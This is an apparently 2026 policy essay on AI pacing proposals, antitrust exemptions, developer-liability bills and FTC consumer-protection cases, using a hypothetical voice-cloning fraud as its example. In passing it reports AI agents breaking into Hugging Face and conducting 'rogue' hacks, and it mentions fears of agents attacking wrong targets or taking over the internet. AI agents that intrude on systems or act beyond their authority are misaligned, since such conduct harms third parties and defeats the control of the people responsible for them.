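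Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing meant giving companies time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had, rather than halting training.

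The antitrust problem arises in the second step. The essay describes some useful kinds of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. The Reuters report *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described this as a call for an exemption from the usual prohibitions on competitors working together.

The first step needs no exemption, because a company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals. It might even achieve part of the second step's purpose. In the hypothetical example with $5 billion in liability, each company slows down once it believes the other will, and credible public reports from evaluators could convince it of that. But a court might infer an agreement if the evaluators carried private information between the companies.

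Amodei's request went further than earlier requests by Anthropic and others. Anthropic had previously asked regulators only for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination existing law permits. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI companies. In March an article in Lawfare suggested that the two agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

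Five days after Amodei's essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier that year. Congress treats this bill as must-pass, so a provision in it can become law without a separate vote. The essay made such a provision much more conspicuous.

Law360 reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust liability that would let them slow development together. A narrower exemption could let them warn each other about a dangerous ability or test each other's models. The requested exemption would protect them from claims that they had illegally agreed not to compete, but would not by itself protect them from claims by people their models had injured, which rest on other laws.

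### The first reactions

Donald Trump said on September 11, the day before the essay, that he was unconcerned about AI's risks and focused on staying ahead of China. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, reports that two of Amodei's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, endorsed his call to slow down. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI, too, would admit independent evaluators, but his reply, which Reece (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*, didn't mention antitrust law.

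Sacks, who had by then left his White House job and co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, also had some sympathy for slowing down. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible. But he told them to stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" (a group of competitors that agree to limit output or fix prices). In his view, they already had good commercial reasons for caution. A company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face incident, he thought, giving up some power for reliability was simply good business.

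Sacks also objected that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei had named as an example, wasn't independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and that Anthropic wanted such evaluators to police competitors who weren't even at the frontier. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. His plan is weaker because those supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas a nonprofit needs the company's continued consent unless Congress requires the company to cooperate.

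On September 14, the conservative writer Bolt (2026) accused Congress of regulatory capture in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*. Bolt observed that AI's opponents and allies were uniting behind regulation, and warned that it could cement the largest companies' dominance.

The most important objections came the next day, from people with power over the outcome. At Georgetown University, Andrew Ferguson, who had kept Khan's merger guidelines at the FTC, said he was giving his personal opinion and noted that Trump would set the government's AI policy. He didn't name Anthropic, but said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would protect incumbents from challengers, and that asking for an exemption as well made the request deeply suspicious.

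That same Tuesday, Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Josh Hawley rejected the exemption at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the director of the FBI. Mark (2026) reposted Politico's account in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of demanding control of the government to "lock in our monopoly status" and keep innovators from challenging them. He said they should stop if they were about to destroy the world. Hawley asked why he should exempt three or four of the most powerful companies in history "so that they can, what, collude together?"

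Cruz and Hawley both opposed the exemption, but for different reasons. Cruz, like Little Tech, worried that an official monopoly would shut out innovators. Hawley worried about the companies' size and power, so his objection would hold even if no startup wanted to compete with them.

The progressive objection, Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), appeared in The American Prospect, also on September 15. Wimbish and Dayen complained of a "mass panic" after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They described Amodei's plan as a way to let the biggest companies coordinate openly, and pointed to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun this "cartelization" by setting up a body to regulate themselves. Amodei had also said on television that the government and the public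 needed "a stake" in AI, which they interpreted as a request for taxpayers' money. They suspected that the companies' real reason for slowing down was that building AI was consuming so much of their investors' money.

In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. The administration's position was now close to the personal opinion Ferguson had given in September.

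### Would an exemption protect the largest companies?

Ferguson had a sound economic reason to worry about the two requests together. A cartel that limits output usually attracts newcomers, who sell what its members withhold. If three developers delay their next models, a fourth can release one and take their customers. The agreement lasts only if something keeps the fourth out, and a strict licensing requirement could do that.

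The airline industry once had both kinds of protection. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Erick Erickson uses as his example of regulatory capture, kept new airlines off the main routes. In the early 1970s, it also let American, TWA and United agree to fly less on some transcontinental routes.

A month before his essay, Amodei defended exemptions for small firms in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker on X. He said that SB 53 exempts every company below a $500 million threshold and that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. He also wanted government tests to be stricter for the most capable models. He wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only "the very best models" and leave companies that were catching up unconstrained, which he said would also help developers of open-weight models.

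Exempting small firms is a good answer to the complaint about compliance costs, but a cartel harms customers even when it costs small firms nothing. Amodei's promise to leave challengers unconstrained is the more relevant part of his reply. If he kept it, customers who didn't want to wait could buy from the challengers, and the leaders would find it hard to charge more for old models. Ferguson was worried about the opposite arrangement.

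Suppose the leading AI companies are six months ahead of a challenger and agree to advance at half speed. If the challenger continues at full speed, it gains half a month on them every month and catches up after a year. Its models are then as dangerous as theirs. If the limit now applies to the challenger too, the challenger can't overtake companies that may have spent the year signing up customers. If the limit doesn't apply, the slowdown has mainly changed which company is ahead. This was Anthropic's own objection to pausing alone.

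Amodei's two accounts of how a slowdown would affect the frontier labs' businesses are also hard to reconcile. In August he wrote that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". In September he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give those companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both could be true if the leading labs kept their positions relative to one another while smaller rivals gained on all of them. But customers and any government deciding whether to grant the exemption would need to know which effect was larger.

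The financial motive that Wimbish and Dayen suspected is plausible for some companies. OpenAI had planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. If a slowdown let it spend a fifth less, it would save $10 billion, and it could avoid falling behind if its competitors had also agreed to slow down. Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety".

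The explanation fits Anthropic less well. Karpf notes that the company had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell its own shares, and Kahn had reported in August that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. A company in that position has less need to save money but more to gain from preserving its lead. That incentive would be a reason to look closely at the terms of any agreement, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real, and Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine.

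### What the critics wanted instead

The critics agreed that Congress should refuse a broad exemption but disagreed about what should happen next. Trump's remarks implied that nothing was needed. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies, not Congress, had the duty to make AI safe. Sacks and Cruz told the companies to slow down on their own if they were really worried.

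Sacks's version of this argument is better than Cruz's because he explained why a company might slow down even if its rivals didn't. In the hypothetical example, a company slows down regardless of its rival once its expected liability from racing reaches $7 billion. A 2.8 percent chance of having to pay $250 billion would be enough, and that sum is in the range Amodei feared for a takeover of the internet. So Sacks could be right if courts would make developers pay that much and the companies believed it, but neither is certain. Ordinary customers also punish only the failures they notice, and the victims of a runaway group of agents might not be customers.

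Anthropic's behavior partly supports Sacks. It committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and within a day OpenAI promised to do the same. But letting outsiders watch is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so these promises are weak evidence that either company would give up a commercial lead on its own.

#### Using existing law

Wimbish and Dayen asked why anyone should panic when the government could "just use existing laws". Existing law may be enough for some kinds of cooperation. A company can send its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department says whether it expects to challenge the plan. An article in ProMarket recommended these letters for an alliance that companies formed to defend against cyberattacks after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. It warned that, without supervision, such an alliance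 could become a front for an illegal cartel.

Congress has also guaranteed the rule of reason for joint research ventures through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If a venture notifies the government, a plaintiff can usually recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount. Three developers could probably use this law to study why AI agents attack the wrong targets. They couldn't use it to agree not to sell their next models, because it doesn't cover general restrictions on what a venture's members sell.

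Free-market economists draw the line between acceptable and anticompetitive collaboration in nearly the same place. In a comment on the agencies' inquiry, the Mercatus Center argued that collaboration in AI can help competition and should be judged mainly by whether it reduces output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. Shared safety research would easily pass this test, but an agreement to improve models more slowly would have trouble passing because its purpose is to slow innovation.

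Existing law therefore leaves a gap where Amodei's proposal was most ambitious. A business review letter also states only what the Justice Department intends to do, so customers and states can still sue. Critics who think a coordinated slowdown would be harmful see this gap as a good thing, but anyone who thinks one is necessary has to find another way to close it.

#### Rules or talks

Hanley and Rao, who had called the exemption a ruse, accepted that some talks about safety should go ahead. In the Washington Monthly in October, they proposed a way to structure such talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Unlike Sacks, they expected government to take charge eventually, and they objected to letting the companies decide how much they are allowed to cooperate in the meantime. Karpf's objection to self-regulation similarly supports a role for government, since he thinks regulation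 can reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

Hawley wanted new legal duties immediately. On the day he rejected the exemption, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At the end of the month he proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. His call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Sacks both wanted liability to restrain the companies, but Sacks thought they were already exposed to it and Hawley wanted Congress to pass a law.

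Felstead had suggested in June that Congress could instead require every frontier developer to stop when its model reached a specified level of danger. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He considered it the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. He also did not want to give AI companies a general exemption, and thought any protection for safety agreements should be narrow, with conditions that kept the companies from using it for ordinary collusion.

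A legal requirement would address Hawley's objection better than Cruz's, because Congress rather than the companies would choose the limit, and a public agency or court could enforce it. But the innovators Cruz is concerned about would also have to obey the limit once their models were capable enough to be covered. A company might also still lobby for a limit that suited its own schedule.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

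On September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, news broke of an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of having already agreed to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that such an agreement could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, soon confirmed one of Felstead's warnings, that the companies would face private plaintiffs whatever the FTC thought of their plan.

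The plaintiffs' hardest task is to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough to show one, because each may have reached the same decision independently. Several executives could separately decide to be more careful after the Hugging Face break-in. Companies are also generally free to ask the government for favorable laws, even ones that would reduce competition, so Amodei's appeal for government support is poor evidence of a conspiracy.

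Still, the public record contains more than parallel behavior. In June Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so, which looks like an offer. In September Altman publicly agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier. A plaintiff could argue that the companies were negotiating in public. But the specific promise in Altman's reply was to let outside evaluators inspect OpenAI's work, which isn't an agreement to produce less.

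The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kahn, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added security controls. If a better model reached subscribers later than planned, OpenAI could reply that it would have paused training even without an agreement.

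Amodei's supporters can also use the suit to argue that companies' lawyers will probably advise them to say less to each other about safety if merely discussing a slowdown in public can lead to expensive litigation. But a broad exemption would also block suits over genuine cartels, which customers often have no other way to uncover.

### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked for a law on frontier AI with five elements. The first three were risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth was speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of building their successors, and the fifth was a broader requirement to pace the frontier. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

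Parts of the original plan had made progress without an antitrust exemption. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated similar steps across the industry. The Trump administration had also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. So although it objected to the companies' request for freedom to coordinate, it was more willing to support outside inspection than its "moat-digging" remark might suggest.

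Amodei also described the second step differently. In September he had written that frontier companies would coordinate to set standards and limits, with government support for the legally difficult parts. In November he summarized this as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. This brings him closer to Felstead's solution, since a company obeying a speed limit set by Congress would hardly need an antitrust exemption.

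It does less to answer Ferguson, who objected to the regulations as well as the exemption. Much would depend on whether the law followed Amodei's August promise to slow only the very best models. If it did, a small company would be free to catch up with Anthropic, but not to build something more dangerous after that.

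## Who pays when an AI system does harm

David Sacks and Senator Josh Hawley both expected lawsuits to make AI developers careful. Some members of Congress have instead proposed reducing developers' liability, and critics of safety regulation disagree about this much more than they did about the antitrust exemption.

### Negligence, product liability and immunity

In a *negligence* suit, the victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the loss. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a $50,000 filter would have cut the chance of a $2 million fraud from 5 percent to 1 percent. The filter would have prevented $80,000 in expected harm,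 so a developer who left it out was probably negligent.

*Product liability* applies to things people sell. The victim argues that a product had a dangerous design, that one item left the factory flawed, or that the seller failed to warn of a hazard. Courts usually hold sellers strictly liable for flawed items, however careful they were, but judge designs and warnings by a standard closer to reasonableness. The law is harder to apply to software because courts have often hesitated to call it a product. Courts also tend to leave purely financial losses to contract law, so someone who loses only money has a weaker claim than someone whose house burns down.

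*Immunity* blocks a suit even if the defendant was careless. The best-known example for technology companies is Section 230, a provision of communications law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. A person defamed in a Facebook comment can sue the commenter but not Facebook, whereas a newspaper can be sued over a letter it prints.

### A hypothetical fraud

A startup with $1 million in the bank publishes an open-weight model that generates speech. A second company, with $40 million, retrains the model to copy a voice from a short recording, removes the startup's safeguard against impersonation and sells the result as a service. One customer, a furniture maker, uses the service to record messages in its owner's voice. A criminal then uses the service to fake a phone call in the owner's voice, the furniture maker's bookkeeper sends $2 million abroad, and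 nobody can find the criminal.

Under current law, the furniture maker would probably sue the second company for negligence, since it removed a safeguard against this kind of fraud. The second company would reply that courts leave financial losses to contract law, and that its contract limits damages to a year's fees. The startup has a better defense because it released the model with the safeguard in place, never dealt with the furniture maker, and could point to the actions of both another company and a criminal between the release and the loss. The most likely result is a settlement in which the second company pays part of the $2 million and the furniture maker bears the rest.

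### The AI LEAD Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products. They argued in their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that AI companies often rush products to market without designing them for safety, and that the most alarming cases are chatbots that contributed to teenagers' deaths. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a victim could win by proving that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express warranty, or sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Victims would have four years to sue, and state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could also sue, according to the National Law Review.

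The bill would help the furniture maker most against the second company. The Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a *deployer* (whoever uses or operates an AI system) counts as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The second company substantially modified the system, and the criminal intentionally misused it. The second company also couldn't use its contract to avoid liability, because the bill makes unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. The furniture maker would still have to show that stolen money is a harm the bill covers. If it did, the second company would probably pay most or all of the $2 million.

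The furniture maker could also sue the startup for not making the safeguard harder to remove. It would need to show that the startup's carelessness was a *proximate cause* of the loss, meaning one close enough to make the startup responsible. The second company's changes make that difficult.

The startup would be in more danger if the second company had hosted the model without changing it. According to the National Law Review, such a deployer can ask the court to drop it as a defendant if the developer is available and solvent. The host might have to stay in the case if the startup had $1 million and couldn't pay a $2 million judgment, but a startup that had just raised $5 million might face the suit alone.

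Open-weight licenses commonly disclaim all liability, but those disclaimers might not hold under the bill, because its rule against unreasonable limits also covers contracts between developers and deployers. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. When the law changes, a closed developer can at least fix or withdraw its model, but a startup that published its weights in 2024 can't fix or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

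According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Hawley and Durbin were therefore proposing a national minimum. BillTrack50 lists five sponsors, but the bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026.

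### The Section 230 bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a narrower bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, in June 2023. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have removed Section 230 protection from any claim over conduct involving the use or provision of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The bill would not have created a new right to sue, so a victim would still have needed a negligence claim or some other legal basis.

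AI companies may not have this immunity anyway. Section 230 covers content provided by someone else, and a chatbot generates its own sentences. An article in Above the Law called the question an ongoing debate. In the hypothetical case, the second company could argue that the criminal wrote the script and chose the voice, while the furniture maker could answer that the service made the recording. The bill would have settled that argument in the furniture maker's favor. The limit in the contract would have remained, so the second company would probably have paid more than it would now but less than under the AI LEAD Act. The startup's position would hardly have changed, because its best defense is that it didn't cause the loss.

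On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Hawley had called the immunity a "subsidy from government" that large technology companies used to censor people, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). His complaint resembles the charge of regulatory capture, except that the favor he objected to was an exemption from the law rather than a new rule.

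The bill's opponents also came from both left and right. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes a letter that the libertarian group TechFreedom organized. Its signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group. They warned of damage to free expression, content moderation and innovation. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* makes the free-market case that Section 230 allowed an enormous expansion of speech and commerce, and that the bill could stop the next one "before it starts".

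Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* objected mainly to the bill's drafting and expressed surprise that Cruz was the one who stopped it. The phrase "use or provision" is broad enough that a court might have found that a messaging service had also lost its protection if it had carried the criminal's recording. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The RISE Act

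On June 12, 2025, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would give AI developers a new immunity from victims' lawsuits over an AI product's errors if a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using the product to serve a client.

To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a *model card* and a *model specification* before deployment. The model card describes the product's training data, testing and limitations, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape its behavior. The developer could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explained each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version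 or discovering a serious new failure, and it would lose its immunity if a missing update caused harm. The immunity would never cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

The bill would change nothing in the hypothetical fraud, because neither the bookkeeper nor the criminal is a licensed professional. Suppose instead that the furniture maker's outside accountant asked the second company's product whether the recording was genuine, got the wrong answer and approved the transfer. Both companies count as developers, since the definition includes anyone who modifies a product or sells it under their own brand. If both had met the conditions for immunity, the accountant or the accountant's insurer would probably pay. If the second company had kept its instructions secret for no good reason, it would lose its immunity, but the startup would not.

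Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity, saying in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. She is right that the shield is narrow, and the disclosures would be useful even to people who never sue. They would also cost a startup much less than a trial. But a model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", which may be companies with large teams for writing such documents.

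PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still waiting in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, in June 2026.

### The SAFE AI Act

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress paid more attention to people who had never chosen to deal with an AI company. At the end of September, senators from both parties sought to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, had drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Senate negotiators were also discussing a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington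 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The most ambitious federal bill with a liability clause is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Their November 19 announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned civil penalties, which go to the government, but no compensation for victims. The full draft they released on December 2 would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

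This clause fits the Hugging Face incident much better than the hypothetical fraud. The act covers frontier models, and the startup's voice model probably isn't one. The voice model also did what the criminal asked, so its action was hardly unintended in the ordinary sense. The furniture maker would have a stronger claim if a frontier model, while working on a task for someone else, broke into the company's bank account and moved the $2 million. The developer would then have to pay, and it would almost certainly have the money.

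The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Supporters of the AI LEAD and RISE Acts will probably have to reintroduce them, because both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| Law | Who could face a suit over the fraud | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | The second company and, less plausibly, the startup | The second company pays part and the furniture maker bears the rest |
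| AI LEAD Act | The same two, with the second company treated as a developer | The second company pays most or all |
| Section 230 bill | The same two, without a Section 230 defense | The second company pays a larger part |
| RISE Act | The same two, unless a licensed professional relied on the AI | As under current law, or the professional's insurer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably nobody under the new clause | As under current law |

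### Whether lawsuits leave less to capture

Supporters of liability argue that, without a licensing agency, incumbents have no regulator to influence. The AI LEAD Act fits this argument well because it does not prescribe particular steps for developing a model. In an endorsement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Transparency Coalition observed that product liability and consumer-protection laws have existed for more than 120 years and cover everything from car brakes to aspirin.

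But companies can still lobby Congress for immunity. The RISE Act would give AI developers limited immunity, and broad immunity can last for decades, as Section 230 has. The leading companies also influence what counts as reasonable care, because courts often compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. A startup could therefore look careless if it had fewer safeguards than Anthropic.

Large companies also limit their liability through contracts. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group in the safety movement, published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm. The bill would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and void contracts that make others cover a developer's losses. Liability is therefore less open to industry capture than licensing, provided that legislators close these loopholes and don't create new ones.

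A harder problem for the safety movement is that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil 2024) argues that creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause, and the Future of Life Institute expects such a rule to make developers more careful before release. It should do so for ordinary accidents, but a developer worth $10 billion whose model causes $500 billion of damage can pay only 2 percent of it. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for testing when the possible harm is catastrophic, even if no one captures the courts.

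### Whether small companies bear the heaviest burden

Libertarians and investors worry more that liability could bankrupt the defendant. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published in From the New World, proposes a federal law that would separate users' liability from researchers' and protect startups and language model developers. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz had wanted much the same during the fight over SB 1047.

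Damages are easier on small companies than compliance costs are, because damages grow with the number of people who use the product, while a safety plan costs about the same whoever writes it. Suppose that each year one user in a million loses $2 million. A large developer with 100 million users and $20 billion in revenue would owe $200 million a year, or 1 percent of its revenue. A startup with 200,000 users and $40 million in revenue would face one claim every five years, which averages $400,000 a year, also 1 percent of its revenue.

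The average doesn't show the difference in risk. When a claim against the startup finally comes, the startup owes $2 million and perhaps as much again in legal fees, a tenth of its revenue in one year. If it has only $1 million in the bank, it may not survive. The large developer can budget for about 100 claims a year and use the same lawyers, experts and evidence in many of them. Large companies can therefore bear the cost of a lawsuit more easily, though they are also sued more often, because victims' lawyers prefer a defendant who can pay.

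Bankruptcy also limits how much the startup can lose, so it has less reason to prevent harm. If there is a 10 percent chance of the $2 million fraud, customers expect to lose $200,000, but a startup with $1 million expects to pay only $100,000. It would not buy a $150,000 safeguard against the fraud, even though the safeguard costs less than customers expect to lose. Exempting startups from liability would make this problem worse.

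With insurance, a startup could pay a yearly premium instead of bearing the full cost of a rare disaster, and the insurer might require the safeguard. But several large insurers have sought permission to exclude AI products from coverage. Until startups can buy insurance at a reasonable price, libertarians are right that liability could ruin a startup, though they exaggerate the average burden.

### Why open models and liability conflict

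The complaint is much stronger for open models, because their use can grow without bringing in more revenue. If 100 million people used copies of a startup's free model, the same rate of loss would produce $200 million in claims a year. The startup would earn nothing from most of those people and couldn't fix their copies.

Legislators could end the original developer's liability once somebody else changes the model. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute does this by treating frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party has substantially altered the AI model. Under this rule, the voice-cloning company would be liable for the fraud and the startup would not. The bill also allows *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any company that shares responsibility. If a court decided that the retraining wasn't substantial and put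 10 percent of the blame on the startup, the startup could still owe the full $2 million if the voice-cloning company was bankrupt.

So liability can depend on what "substantially" means. Someone can remove a model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. If that counts as a substantial alteration, the original developer escapes liability in the case the safety movement fears, and the victim can sue only a criminal who has disappeared. If it doesn't, the developer is liable for sabotage it couldn't prevent. SB 1047 used a spending threshold for fine-tuning, which was easier to apply but left the original developer responsible for changes that cost less than the threshold.

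The critics who had jointly opposed the antitrust exemption divided over liability. Hawley joined Democrats such as Durbin and Blumenthal, children's groups and much of the safety movement in supporting liability for developers. Cruz, Lummis, the free-market institutes and investors such as Midha resisted it, and civil-liberties groups joined some of them over Section 230. Not all libertarians oppose lawsuits, however. Dean Ball's draft statute would limit state rules on how developers build and release models, partly to protect startups and open-source communities, but would preserve the common law, including ordinary negligence claims. A libertarian who trusts courts more than regulators could accept that, and might object to the RISE Act because Congress would cancel people's existing claims to benefit one industry.

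Antimonopolists who support open models face a harder choice. Lina Khan supported open weights and warned about voice-cloning fraud in the same speech, but she didn't say who should compensate the victims. If the original developer must pay, publishing weights will be safest for companies as rich as Nvidia or Meta, and for Chinese developers whose assets American courts can't easily reach. If only the company that modified the model must pay, more startups can afford to publish, but victims may recover nothing if that company has no money.

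## Consumer-protection rules, from the Rytr order to children's chatbots

Consumer-protection law lets a public agency bring a case over AI even if no victim is willing to sue, and sometimes before anyone has lost money. Critics of AI safety regulation mostly agreed about companies that lie to their customers and about children's chatbots, but they divided over almost everything else. They divided even though the main statute is old and covers products already on sale, which might have made it easier to accept than new liability rules.

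### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices, with a separate test for each. A practice is *deceptive* if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important to them. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that advertises its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer without checking the chatbot's advice has probably deceived its customers. Leaving their conversations on an unprotected server is probably unfair, even if the company never promised security.

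Lina Khan applied both tests to AI without waiting for Congress. In December 2023, her FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighborhoods. On September 25, 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five more cases, under the name Operation AI Comply, against companies that used AI hype or sold AI for deceptive purposes. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the two Republican commissioners, supported the case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". Only the case against Rytr divided the commission, 3–2 along party lines, according to *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position*.

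### The Rytr case

Rytr sold a writing service with 43 tools for emails, blogs, product descriptions and other text. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. One tool wrote reviews from a name, a title and a choice of tone. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, gives the example of a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

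According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 68 seconds. Another generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services.

Khan and the other two Democrats alleged that Rytr had broken the law in two ways. They called the tool unfair because it was likely to fill the market with reviews that shoppers couldn't tell from real ones, which would also take sales from honest businesses. They also accused Rytr of supplying its subscribers with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This doctrine comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought from it knew the labels were false. The Court still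 held the company responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers. The majority applied the doctrine to Rytr because they believed its tool had little or no legitimate use.

#### The dissents

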